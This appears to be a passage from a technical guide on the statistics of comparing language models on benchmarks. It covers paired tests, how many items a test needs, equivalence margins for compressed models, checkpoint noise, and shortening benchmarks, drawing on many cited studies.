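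The evaluator can estimate the disagreement rate from a small pilot run. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb for when there is no pilot, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models. The variance of the paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p), the variance of one model's answers. At 80% accuracy that is 0.16, so detecting a 2-point gap takes about 3,140 items, half the number needed with separate samples. Kotawala found a similar saving in 40 comparisons among five open models, where pairing reduced the number of items by a median factor of 2.15. A disagreement rate of 10% is therefore rather optimistic for models from different developers, though two versions of one model may disagree less.

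Kotawala also warns against a shortcut that uses the variance of one model's answers where the formula needs the variance of the difference. For models with 65% and 60% accuracy whose answers have a correlation of 0.3, the shortcut gives 515 items instead of 1,028.

### Gaps too small for the benchmark

If the number of items is fixed, the evaluator can rearrange the formula to find the smallest gap that the test has an 80% chance of detecting, 2.80 × √(d/n). *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) applies this to two ways of choosing frames for a model that answers questions about videos. The two methods disagreed on 35 of 200 items, so the smallest such gap was 8.3 points. The test would have had only an even chance of detecting a true gap of 5.8 points. One method was correct on 18 of the disputed items and the other on 17, which is weak evidence that the methods are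 equally good. Showing that they are would require an equivalence test with a margin declared in advance.

Public leaderboards often rank models on gaps of this kind. Kotawala calculated how many items it would take to detect each displayed gap with 80% power, and found that the benchmark had too few in 11 of the 40 comparisons. Benchmarks had too few items for every gap of 2 points or less and enough for every gap above 5. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 items, 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbours were too small to detect with that power.

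Kotawala's calculation doesn't show that these rankings are wrong, and it is more useful for planning the next test. Kotawala points out that for a single pair of models it contains no more information than the p-value. A gap can be statistically significant even if the benchmark had less than an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size. *Ask Which, Not How Good* cites a 2026 analysis by the Machine Learning Society, which also found that many published gaps are small enough to be noise.

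### Comparing how well models predict text

An evaluator can also compare models by their *loss*, which doesn't require marking answers right or wrong. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and its loss is the average of −ln(probability) for the tokens that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that models trained on small budgets will gradually catch up with the best ones, because extra computing power reduces the loss by less and less. As part of the argument, they calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts better. The observer goes through the text one token at a time, adding up the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, and stops when the total favours one model by ln 19. For a 5% chance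 of picking the wrong model, the expected number of tokens is

0.9 × ln 19/ΔL ≈ 2.65/ΔL,

where ΔL is the difference in loss. A difference of 0.01 takes about 265 tokens and a difference of 0.005 takes about 530. Halving the gap doubles the amount of text here, whereas it quadruples the number of test items.

The two results are more similar than they look, because the difference in loss grows roughly with the square of the error in the predicted probability. Suppose one model correctly predicts that a fair coin lands heads 50% of the time and another predicts 51%. Their losses differ by about 0.0002. If the second model predicts 50.5% instead, the difference is about 0.00005. Halving the error divides the difference in loss by four, so the observer needs four times as many tosses to tell the models apart.

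Gundlach and colleagues do not settle how well their assumptions hold for real text. The stopping rule has a 5% error rate if the text could have come from one of the two models, but human writing comes from neither. The log ratio of the two models' probabilities might then vary more from token to token than the rule allows for. For example, if its variance were 0.1 and the loss gap 0.01, the observer would pick the worse model about 36% of the time. The observer could restore the 5% rate by waiting for the summed log ratio to reach a higher threshold. But if the variance stayed the same as the gap shrank, halving the gap would quadruple the text needed.

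### Running each item several times

Two models may disagree on an item only because one of them happened to answer badly on that run. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items on one run and 8 on the next, but its verdict changed on 7 of the 18 (39%).

An evaluator can average out this kind of noise by running each item several times. The earlier formula for the variance of a score, B/n + W/(nr), also gives the variance of the gap between two models' scores. Pairing reduces B, the variance from differences between items, because the same items are hard for similar models. Repeats reduce the effect of W, the variance from differences between repeated answers.

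Sida Wang measured variation between repeated answers and variation between items on many benchmarks, and found that the first usually contributed more to the variation in the paired difference. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that score near 50% have to be about 11 points apart for the difference to be significant without pairing or averaging repeated answers. Either method alone reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

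Running the same test items again can't reduce the uncertainty about how models would do on other items. If one model reliably gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, a different 100 questions might well reverse their order.

### Comparing models during training

Developers often compare two ways of training a model, such as two sets of training data, by testing *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model saved during training. The result depends partly on which checkpoints they test. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Signal and Noise* that scores on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of a model with a billion parameters. A developer who compared only final checkpoints could easily mistake variation of this size for an improvement.

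Adding items removes only part of this variation. Heineman and colleagues took random samples of different sizes from six benchmarks. All six became more reliable up to about 1,000 items, but beyond that some improved very little. Scores on 300 questions from ARC Easy, a simpler set of science questions, varied less between checkpoints than scores on 30,000 questions that a language model generated with a tool called AutoBencher. Presumably some of the variation comes from answers to individual items flipping between right and wrong, which averages out on a larger test, while the rest affects many items together.

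Detecting a 1-point gap between two finished models with a disagreement rate of 10% takes about 7,850 items, so the 1,000-item figure is not a general limit on useful test size. Heineman and colleagues studied a different problem, whether comparing small models predicts which training data will be better for a larger one. They divided the spread of scores between models by the variation between checkpoints, and this *signal-to-noise ratio* explained 63% of the variance in how well benchmarks predicted the larger models' order. Choosing items that separate many models can raise the ratio.

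Averaging the scores of several late checkpoints also raised the share of pairs that small models' scores ranked correctly, from 68.9% to 71.3% for an average over 30 tasks. Scoring models on the probability they gave to the right answer often helped much more. On a set of hard mathematics problems, it raised the share from 51% to 90%, probably because small models solve so few of the problems that their accuracy is mostly noise. All of these models were small by current standards, so the gains may differ for leading models.

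Sida Wang objects to measuring noise only by the variation between checkpoints. Every checkpoint is tested on the same items, so one training run might lead another at every checkpoint and still fall behind on a new sample of items. Heineman and colleagues reasonably reply that some benchmarks have little sampling error but a lot of variation between checkpoints. Developers need to allow for both sources of noise. Wang did so for two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, by resampling the items and averaging over five consecutive checkpoints. The gap between the runs rose from 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant, to 3.5.

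### Related items and multiple comparisons

The formulas for the number of items assume that the items are independent. If one model is much better at chemistry and the other at law, the gap depends heavily on which subjects are in the test. The usual correction multiplies the number of items by

1 + (m − 1) × ICC,

where m is the average number of items per group and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how similar the paired differences are within a group. Even a small correlation matters when groups are large.

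Kotawala applied this to the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, which have about 859 items each. The models ranked fourth and fifth were 6.6 points apart. If the items were independent, 432 would be enough to detect that gap. The correlation within subjects was only 0.036, but accounting for it raised the requirement to 13,621 items, more than the benchmark contains. Among the top ten models, the benchmark had too few items to detect 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbours when items were treated as independent, and 6 when the correlation was included.

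The extra items would have to come from new subjects, because the calculation holds the number of items per subject fixed. An evaluator who wants to say which model knows more in general needs this correction, which allows for a different choice of subjects, but one who cares only about these 14 subjects doesn't. Kotawala treats the result as a sensitivity analysis because 14 is a small number of groups and other groupings gave between 5 and 9 gaps that were too small.

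Testing many pairs of models raises the chance of a false alarm. Ten models form 45 pairs, so if all ten were equally good, separate tests at the 5% level would produce about two false alarms on average. The evaluator can again divide the 5% equally, this time among the tests (the *Bonferroni correction*). For Kotawala's 40 comparisons, this multiplied the required number of items by 2.11 and raised the number of comparisons with too few items from 11 to 14.

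*Holm's method* gives the same protection against false alarms but is less strict. With 40 tests, the evaluator compares the smallest p-value with 5%/40, the next smallest with 5%/39 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences that the evaluator reports. It suits a search for promising leads, where a few false alarms are acceptable.

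McNemar's test, like the earlier interval calculations, assumes that the evaluator fixes the number of items in advance. Some tests remain valid however often the evaluator checks the results, but they need more data. Kotawala found that one such test needed 2.15 times as many items on MMLU-Pro.

The simplest protection is to decide in advance which comparisons matter. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* reports 28 comparisons that were fixed in writing before the main data were collected, and applies Holm's method both to those 28 and to all 40 comparisons eventually made. A law firm that picks two models before seeing any results, and tests them once on a fixed number of its own documents, makes only one comparison and doesn't need to adjust for others.

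## Showing that two models differ by less than a margin

Evaluators sometimes hope to find no difference between two models. A developer who compresses a model to make it cheaper to run wants to tell customers that it works as well as before, and a firm whose supplier has switched to a new version wants to know whether its old test results still apply. A non-significant result from McNemar's test can't show that the two models perform equally well, because there may have been too few test items to detect a difference.

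*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) compares versions of a seven-billion-parameter model that store each parameter in fewer and fewer bits. On 67 tasks that involved using software tools in Polish, the 8-bit version succeeded on 7 that the 3-bit version failed, and the reverse happened on 8. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1, the weakest possible evidence of a difference. But the 90% confidence interval for the gap runs from 8 points worse for the 3-bit version to 11 points better, so 67 tasks are too few to rule out a drop of 8 points, which most users would care about.

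Large tests have the opposite problem. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) found in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that a one-sided version of McNemar's test could confidently detect drops of only 0.3 points. Customers who insisted on "no significant difference" would therefore penalise developers for testing thoroughly.

### The two one-sided tests

Data can rule out a difference between two models that is large enough to matter, but no amount of data can show that the difference is exactly zero. An *equivalence test* therefore starts from the assumption that the models differ by at least a *margin*, m, and checks whether the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. The evaluator sets m in advance as the largest difference they consider unimportant. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) traces the method to drug research, where the aim is often to show that a cheaper drug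 works as well as an existing one.

The procedure for two models, A and B, is:

1. Declare the margin before seeing any results.
2. Estimate the disagreement rate from a pilot or from similar models, and calculate how many items the test needs.
3. Draw that many items (n) at random from the domain and run both models on them with the same settings. Count the items that only A gets right (b) and those that only B gets right (c).
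4. Calculate the gap, (b − c)/n, and its standard error, with the formula for paired answers.
5. Test whether A's lead is smaller than m, then whether B's lead is smaller than m. Each test passes if the gap is more than 1.645 standard errors inside the limit.
6. Conclude that the models differ by less than m only if both tests pass.

Both tests pass exactly when the 90% confidence interval, which is the gap plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, lies between −m and m. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% chance of error. The chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%, because the true difference can't be beyond both limits at once.

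In the earlier example with 1,000 items, A alone got 60 right and B alone got 40. The gap is 2 points, with a 90% interval from 0.4 to 3.6 points. With a margin of 4 points, the models are equivalent. With a margin of 2 points, the evaluator can't conclude that they are, and should just report the interval.

The interval also excludes zero, so these models are detectably different but still equivalent within the 4-point margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, reports that four of 12 models did detectably better in one language than in the other, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points and all 12 models passed an equivalence test with a 10-point margin. That margin is too wide for someone who cares about a gap of 4 points.

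### How many items the test needs

Suppose the true difference is zero. For both tests to pass, the observed gap must be within m − 1.645 standard errors of zero. A normally distributed gap has an 80% chance of falling within 1.28 standard errors of zero, so for 80% power m has to be 1.645 + 1.28 = 2.93 standard errors. With a disagreement rate of d, the standard error is √(d/n), and solving for n gives

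n = 8.56 × d/m².

With 10% disagreement and a margin of 2 points, the test takes about 2,140 items, slightly more than the 1,960 needed to detect a 2-point gap. As with detection, halving the margin quadruples the number of items.

The test requires many more items if the models differ slightly. If A is 1 point better and the margin is 2 points, the true difference is only 1 point below the margin. The formula becomes n = 6.18 × d/(m − δ)², where δ is the true difference, and the test requires about 6,180 items. If the true difference equals the margin, the test will pass only 5% of the time, however many items the evaluator adds.

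The second formula has a smaller constant because, when the true difference is not zero, the observed gap is likely to cross only one of the limits. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* (Shieh, 2016) makes the same distinction between zero and non-zero differences.

Since only items on which the two models disagree are evidence, Kübler and colleagues recommend removing items whose results are unlikely to change. They cut MMLU-Pro almost in half while keeping most of the items that did change. In an equivalence test, the evaluator must then adjust the margin. If the discarded half contains no disagreements, a 2-point gap on the full benchmark becomes a 4-point gap on the remaining half. A 2-point margin on the shorter test would therefore be equivalent to a 1-point margin on the full one.

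### How much compressed models change

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, used public records of individual answers to measure how often compressed models disagreed with their originals. The comparison covered 1,707 combinations of model and task, with models ranging from 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. The median disagreement rate was 12.0%, about five times the median change in score of 2.2 points, because most of the gains and losses cancelled out.

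In 145 of the comparisons the two models had identical scores, but in 128 of those they got different items right. In the most extreme case, a model and its compressed version both got 42.9% of 198 geography questions right, but each got 34 questions right that the other got wrong.

Newer compressed models differed less from their originals. The median disagreement rate was 13.7% among 1,398 comparisons that mostly involved volunteers' compressed versions of 2023 models, and 4.8% among 309 comparisons that involved one company's compressed versions of Llama 3.1. The change in score fell by almost the same factor, so the ratio of disagreement rate to score change stayed near five.

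That ratio depends partly on the length of the tests. Of the 1,707 comparisons, 1,311 come from MMLU, whose 57 subjects Singh counts separately. On a test of 247 questions, two equally good models that disagree on 14% of them would typically score 1.6 points apart by chance. Much of the median change of 2.2 points may therefore be noise, and the ratio could be well above five on longer tests.

Short tests are also the reason most of the comparisons were inconclusive. With a margin of 2 points, 1,207 (71%) showed neither equivalence nor a significant difference. Of the rest, 121 showed equivalence and 390 showed a significant difference, with 11 counted in both groups.

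Singh used the disagreement rates to calculate the required test sizes for 11 benchmarks. These sizes are minimums because Singh assumed that the true difference between the models is zero.

| Benchmark | Median disagreement | Margin of 3 points | 2 points | 1 point | 2 points, for full 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 3.4% | 231 | 519 | 2,076 | 720 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 4.4% | 303 | 681 | 2,721 | 940 |
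| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 4.5% | 309 | 695 | 2,777 | 960 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4.8% | 333 | 749 | 2,993 | 1,040 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 5.2% | 356 | 800 | 3,200 | 1,110 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 5.3% | 368 | 827 | 3,305 | 1,140 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 7.7% | 527 | 1,184 | 4,735 | 1,640 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 7.9% | 542 | 1,218 | 4,870 | 1,690 |
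| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 9.2% | 629 | 1,416 | 5,661 | 1,960 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 14.0% | 962 | 2,164 | 8,656 | 3,000 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 14.1% | 972 | 2,186 | 8,741 | 3,030 |
| All comparisons | 12.0% | 825 | 1,855 | 7,420 | 2,570 |

The table includes the last column because Singh's sample sizes are too small to give the stated 80% power. Singh uses the constant 6.18, while the formulas in Lakens and Shieh give 8.56 when the true difference is zero. At Singh's sizes, each one-sided test fails 20% of the time, and the two tests fail on different samples, so both pass only 60% of the time. On MMLU, 80% power requires about 1,330 items for a margin of 3 points, 3,000 for 2 points and 12,000 for 1 point.

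The number of items needed depends on how often the models disagree, not on how hard the questions are. GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs about a third as many items. The rows for MMLU-Pro and IFEval are rough guides because they are based on five and eight comparisons, respectively. MMLU's test set of about 14,000 questions is just large enough for a 1-point margin at the median disagreement rate. GSM8K's test set of 1,319 questions is too small even for a 2-point margin at full power.

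### Choosing between two compressed versions

Two compressed versions of the same model can be even harder to tell apart. Singh compared two popular compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ, on four small models and two benchmarks. Both methods use a small sample of text to decide how to compress the model. Singh drew five samples and gave each one to both methods.

On 1,000 GSM8K problems, the GPTQ version of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 74.28% and the AWQ version 73.70%, a gap of 0.58 points, but the two versions disagreed on 17.66% of the problems. By Singh's formula, showing that they differ by less than 2 points would take 2,730 items, or about 3,780 for full 80% power. Singh's 1,000 problems are therefore too few to support a claim of equivalence, though this doesn't show that GPTQ and AWQ differ.

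The better method also depended on the sample of text. On these problems, GPTQ did better with four of the samples and AWQ with one. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the better method changed at least once. Averaging over all five samples made the order much more stable, so a developer comparing compression methods should compress each model several times, using a different sample each time. An equivalence test on one compressed copy supports a claim about only that copy.

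### What developers report

Singh also examined 17 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, from research papers, model descriptions and software documentation. One did not meet the inclusion rule, and none of the other 16 had a declared margin. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six gave a number the developers had measured afterwards, such as the percentage of the original score that the compressed model kept.

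None of the 16 released item-by-item results for the tasks behind the claim, so outsiders can't run a paired test. Three released such results for other tasks.

The number of items was less of a problem. Singh had enough information to check eleven of the claims against a 2-point margin, using disagreement rates from similar models. Ten had enough items, and they still do with the larger constant. The exception was the original GPTQ paper, which had 1,838 items and needed 2,010, though 1,838 would have been enough if the disagreement rate had been slightly lower. Singh does not call any of the claims false, and 16 sources are too few to describe the whole field. Most of these developers could have supported a claim of equivalence within 2 points if they had declared the margin and published data they presumably already had.

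### Bad tests make models look alike

Careless work tends to hide the result a researcher hopes for in a test for a difference, but it can help produce the hoped-for result in an equivalence test. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns that a trial that is bad at detecting differences makes treatments look more similar than they are.

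Marking errors can also hide differences between models in AI evaluation. Singh marked one small model's answers to GSM8K with two filters that come with the same testing software. The same answers scored 23.2% with the strict filter and 56.6% with the flexible one. The strict filter rejected 617 of 1,000 answers, many of them because the model had written a dollar sign before the number. If two models both write the dollar sign, the strict filter marks both wrong on those items and hides any difference between them there.

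Drug researchers can check for this by including a third group that gets a placebo. If the trial can't distinguish the established drug from the placebo, it can't show that the new drug is equivalent either. Similarly, an AI evaluator can include a model known to be different. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) did this when comparing designs for language models that send each token to a few specialised parts of the network. One design outside the main group had a clearly lower loss than the best of the others, by 0.033. Detecting this difference makes the similarity within the main group more believable.

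### Carrying a finished map to a new model

Suppose an evaluator has mapped a model's success rates across a domain, and the developer then releases a new version. The evaluator would like to keep using the old map, but how much of it still applies depends on how often the two versions' results differ.

Let η be the largest share of the domain on which they could disagree, and take a part of the domain with weight w, meaning that it makes up a share w of the whole. Disagreements inside that part can't outnumber all the disagreements in the domain, so

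w × (disagreement rate within the part) ≤ η,

and the disagreement rate within the part is at most η/w. The success rates of the two versions on that part also differ by at most η/w. If the versions disagree on at most 1% of the domain, they could still disagree on 50% of a part that makes up 2% of it.

| Disagreement over the whole domain | Most possible within half the domain | Within a tenth | Within a fiftieth |
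|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |
| 1% | 2% | 10% | 50% |
| 4.8% | 9.6% | 48% | 100% |
| 12% | 24% | 100% | 100% |

The last two rows use Singh's medians for compressed Llama 3.1 models and for all comparisons. At 12%, a map with ten equal tasks doesn't carry over to the new version at all in the worst case, because every item in any one task could have changed.

The evaluator can estimate η by running both versions on random items. By the zero-failure bound, if the versions agree on all of 299 items, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that η is at most 1%. Suppose the map covers 57 equally large subjects and the evaluator wants each old success rate to remain valid to within 5 points, on top of the error already in the map. Then η has to be below 0.09%, and showing this takes about 3,400 items in a row without a disagreement. That is far fewer than the 21,945 items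 needed to map every subject again, but few new versions would pass. A compressed model with a disagreement rate of 12% would usually fail within the first ten items.

The bound describes the worst case. If disagreements were spread evenly, a 1% rate overall would mean about 1% in every part, but some evidence suggests that they cluster. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) describes earlier research by Proskurina and colleagues, who found that compression did the most harm on items where the original model had low confidence. A part of the domain that was difficult for the original model may therefore change much more than the average.

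Some disagreement is noise. Kübler and colleagues found that marks often changed even without compression, because small rounding differences can alter a model's answer. The bound on success rates still holds, but it overstates how much compression changed the model. Running the original model twice shows roughly how much disagreement would occur without compression.

A bound on the difference in average scores does not give even the η/w limit. Suppose contract summaries make up 2% of a law firm's work and the old version got all of them right. The new version gets them all wrong, but gets right an equal number of other items that the old version got wrong. The average is unchanged, so with enough items the new version would pass an equivalence test with any margin. The disagreement rate is 4%, so the firm can at least tell from it that a part of this size could have changed completely. Singh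 recommends reporting the change in score together with the disagreement rate, which anyone who wants to reuse an old map needs.

### Choosing the margin

The margin should depend on the consequences of a mistake. Suppose a law firm processes 10,000 documents a month, a compressed model would save it $2,000 a month, and each extra mistake costs $20 to correct. The saving would cover 100 extra mistakes, or 1% of the documents, so the margin should be no more than 1 point. The margin should be smaller if some mistakes cost far more than $20.

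The same margin allows a larger relative increase in errors when accuracy is high. A 2-point drop from 60% accuracy raises the number of errors by a twentieth, while the same drop from 97% raises it by two-thirds. For a very reliable model, it may be better to start from the largest acceptable increase in errors and convert that into points.

The European Medicines Agency expects drug companies to justify the margin in clinical terms and fix it in advance. If no feasible trial can rule out a relevant difference, the agency says, a company should admit this instead of picking an "arbitrary achievable margin". Lakens, by contrast, says that psychologists with no theoretical or practical basis for a margin can use the smallest effect they have the resources to study, and readers will see from a wide margin that the study was uninformative. This is sensible for research, where someone else can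 run a larger study later. The agency's rule is better for deciding whether to use a model, because the evaluator's budget doesn't affect how much harm a worse model does.

Some papers justify their margins better than others. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, which is about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores and smaller than the typical disagreement between human raters. The paper also gives results for margins of 5 and 7 points, so readers can apply their own standard.

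A small change in the margin can change the result. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, 5 of 10 pairs of designs were equivalent at a margin of 0.02 in loss, and all 10 were at 0.03. A researcher who picked the margin after seeing the data could have reported either result.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, avoids choosing a margin by giving the smallest one that its data support. For two models, this is the size of the gap plus 1.645 standard errors, or 3.6 points in the 1,000-item example. Readers can then judge whether that margin is small enough for their needs. But a buyer should set a limit before seeing the number, because it is easy to decide afterwards that 3.6 points is close enough.

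### When only a loss matters

A buyer rarely objects if the new model is better, so the evaluator can drop one of the two tests and check only that the new model is not worse by m or more. Statisticians call this a *non-inferiority test*. The new model passes if the lower end of the 90% interval for its score minus the old one's is above −m. If the true difference is zero, 80% power requires 6.18 × d/m² items, the formula Singh used. The published sample sizes are therefore correct for this one-sided question. The law firm with a 1-point margin and 10% disagreement would need about 6,180 documents.

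If the new model is slightly better, the test needs fewer items. With a true improvement of 1 point, the firm needs only about 1,550 items, because the true difference is then 2 points from the margin.

The European Medicines Agency normally asks for a 95% interval instead of a 90% one, which cuts the chance of wrongly accepting a worse treatment from 5% to 2.5% and raises the constant from 6.18 to 7.85. *Is a Single Nephrographic Phase Computed Tomography Sufficient for Detecting Urothelial Carcinoma*, a medical trial, used this stricter standard to compare a simpler scan with the usual four-phase one in the same patients. The margin of 7.5 points of diagnostic accuracy applied in only one direction, because higher accuracy would not be a reason to reject the simpler scan.

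A two-sided margin is still useful when a change in either direction is a problem. For example, a researcher who wants to replace a model halfway through an experiment needs the new one to be neither worse nor better.

### Small losses that add up

If a developer compares each new version only with the one before, ten updates that each lose just under 1 point can all pass a test with a 1-point margin, even though together they lower the score by almost 10 points. Drug researchers call this *bio-creep*. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated repeated updates to medical software and found that bio-creep happened regularly under simple approval rules.

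Comparing every version with the original prevents the losses from adding up in this way, but it allows a model that has improved to get worse again. It also doesn't solve the problem of repeated testing. If a developer submits 20 versions that are all exactly at the margin, on average one will pass by luck. Feng and colleagues propose rules that limit the expected number of bad approvals over the whole series. In their simulations, these rules still approved most of the useful updates that simpler rules would have.

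The maximum error from reusing a map grows in the same way with each update. If each of ten updates disagrees with the model before it on at most 1% of the domain, the last could disagree with the original model on up to 10%.

### A margin for every task

An average can hide a large loss on one task, so an evaluator may want to set a margin for each task. Feng and colleagues do this for medical software. An update has to stay within the margin on every measure, such as the share of sick patients it detects and the share of healthy patients it clears, and improve at least one.

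An evaluator who only wants to claim that the models are equivalent on every task does not need to divide the 5% chance of error among the tasks. The claim is false only if the models differ on some task by more than its margin, and that task has at most a 5% chance of passing. An evaluator who instead reports whichever tasks pass does have to divide it, just as when comparing many pairs of models.

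Getting every subject to pass is difficult. If 57 subjects each have an 80% chance of passing, the chance that all of them pass is about 3 in a million. For an 80% chance that all 57 pass, each needs a 99.6% chance. With 14% disagreement and a 2-point margin, that takes about 7,200 items per subject, or 410,000 in total. With a 5-point margin, it takes about 1,150 per subject, or 65,500 in total, which is more than four times the size of MMLU's test set.

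Allowing wider margins on some tasks can greatly reduce the number of test items needed. Suppose a law firm uses a model for 20 tasks, and a second model disagrees with it on 10% of the items in each. Showing that the two are equivalent to within 2 points on every task would take about 88,000 items in total. If the firm needs 2 points only for contract summaries and can accept 5 points for the other 19 tasks, it would take about 17,700.

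## Ranking many models with a short fixed test

Developers and leaderboards often have to rank dozens of models, then place each new model soon after it appears. Running every model on a benchmark of 10,000 items is expensive, and many of those items don't affect the ranking. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on shortening benchmarks and reports that for several popular benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, fewer than 20% of the items can give results close to those of the full set.

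A short fixed test gives the same items to every model. The evaluator builds one in five steps:

1. Collect a response matrix by running the full benchmark on a varied group of models, or by using published item-by-item results.
2. Drop the items that every model passes or every model fails. Keep the failed ones in reserve, because better models may start to pass them.
3. Select a subset of the remaining items.
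4. Check the subset on models that played no part in the selection, preferably newer and stronger ones.
5. Declare the smallest gap on the full benchmark that the short test can resolve, and treat models closer together than that as tied.

### How many pairs an item separates

Twelve models form 66 pairs. If k models pass an item and the other 12 − k fail it, the item separates each model that passed from each that failed, which makes k(12 − k) pairs. This number is the item's *separating value*.

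| Models that pass | 0 or 12 | 1 or 11 | 2 or 10 | 3 or 9 | 4 or 8 | 5 or 7 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs separated | 0 | 11 | 20 | 27 | 32 | 35 | 36 |

In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, Pall (2026) applied this count to the results of 12 models on a benchmark of 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. The average item separated 22.9% of the pairs of models, but items varied widely in how many pairs they separated.

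| Models that pass | Items | Share of items | Share of total separating value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or none | 148 | 36.5% | 0% |
| 1 or 11 | 72 | 17.7% | about 13% |
| 2, 3 or 10 | 52 | 12.8% | about 18% |
| 4 to 9 | 134 | 33.0% | 68.9% |

Dropping the 148 items in the top row does not affect the ranking of these 12 models. McNemar's test uses only the items on which two models disagree, so each pair's p-value is exactly the same on the remaining 258 items as on all 406. The gaps between models widen, from 2 points to 3.1 for example, because the same number of disagreements is a larger share of the shorter test.

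Pall concludes that covering a subject and separating systems are different goals. All 12 models passed 143 of the 148 items and none passed the other five, so these items do not separate the models. The 143 passes are still useful evidence for a bank that wants to know whether a model can read Indian regulations.

Predicting which items will separate models is difficult. Pall's benchmark labels each question easy, medium or hard by the number of reasoning steps it takes, but accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of the 12 models. The procedure therefore starts with a response matrix.

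Separating value doesn't account for which models pass an item. An item that only the six weakest models pass separates 36 pairs, just like one that only the six strongest pass, but it pushes the ranking in the wrong direction. The evaluator should therefore also check item discrimination. Neither measure accounts for overlap, so several items with high values may all separate the same pairs.

The number of items needed also depends on how the evaluator marks the answers. Pall marked the same answers by strict text matching and then with a language model as judge, and the two rankings were not positively correlated. One DeepSeek model came last under strict matching, seventh under the judge, and joint first when an answer counted as correct if either method accepted it. A short test can at best reproduce the ranking that the full benchmark gives under one marking rule.

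### Choosing the items

The simplest method is to draw items at random and average the scores. It needs no earlier results, so an evaluator can skip the first two steps, and on average it gives the same score as the full benchmark.

Other methods try to improve the selection by using the wording of the items. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) selects prompts whose meanings represent the whole collection. On 35 benchmarks and 18 leading models, this preserved scores better than 12 alternatives, some of which used earlier models' results. Ling and colleagues warn that questions with very different wording may still test the same ability.

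An evaluator who has a response matrix can keep only the items of middling difficulty. *MemRiskBench* (2026) describes such a rule from Ndzomga, who kept the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier systems had passed. With 12 models, these would be the items that separate at least 32 pairs. On eight benchmarks for AI agents, the rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, and the resulting ranking still had a correlation of about 0.94 with the ranking from all the tasks. Ndzomga also found that rankings held up when the models or the software around them changed, but predictions of scores got worse.

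Clustering methods select a few items to represent the rest. New methods are still usually compared with two from 2024, Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks. Anchor Points groups items on which earlier models behaved alike, then picks the central item of each group. tinyBenchmarks uses a similar procedure but first describes the items with item response theory. Its 100-item versions of larger benchmarks predicted full scores to within about 2 points.

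The choice of items may matter less than how the evaluator uses the answers. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods of estimating full benchmark scores on 19 benchmarks, allowing 50 items for each new model. One method drew the 50 items at random, then fitted a regression on earlier models' results to predict the full score from those answers. When the new models resembled the earlier ones, this reduced the average error by 37% compared with averaging the 50 answers. The best version of tinyBenchmarks reduced it by 30%.

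Zhang and colleagues then predicted the strongest models' scores using only the weaker models' results, as is usually necessary when a new model comes out. Most of the methods no longer beat the plain average of a random sample. The exception uses predictions only to correct that average. It adds roughly the predicted success rate on the untested items minus the predicted rate on the 50 tested ones, which lowers the estimate if the sample happens to be easy. But the gains were modest, and they shrank as the gap between the new and old models' performance grew.

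Evaluators can also use the full text of models' answers, which leaderboards often store. In *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026) convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They measure how similar a new model's answers are to those of earlier models and predict its score from theirs, so the new model's answers don't need marking. The table gives the average error in points on a set of legal tasks and a set of mathematics problems.

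| Method | 1 item | 4 items | 16 items | 64 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal tasks, plain average | 46.2 | 19.6 | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| Legal tasks, stored answers | 9.0 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Mathematics, plain average | 35.3 | 16.7 | 7.9 | 3.9 |
| Mathematics, stored answers | 14.7 | 10.5 | 8.2 | 7.0 |

The models on this leaderboard have similar scores, so predicting the earlier models' average, without testing the new model, gives an error of 9.3 points. With one legal question, the method reduces that error only to 9 points. It is more useful at 4 or 16 items. In mathematics it was worse than a plain average from 16 items onwards, perhaps because a wrong solution can read much like a right one.

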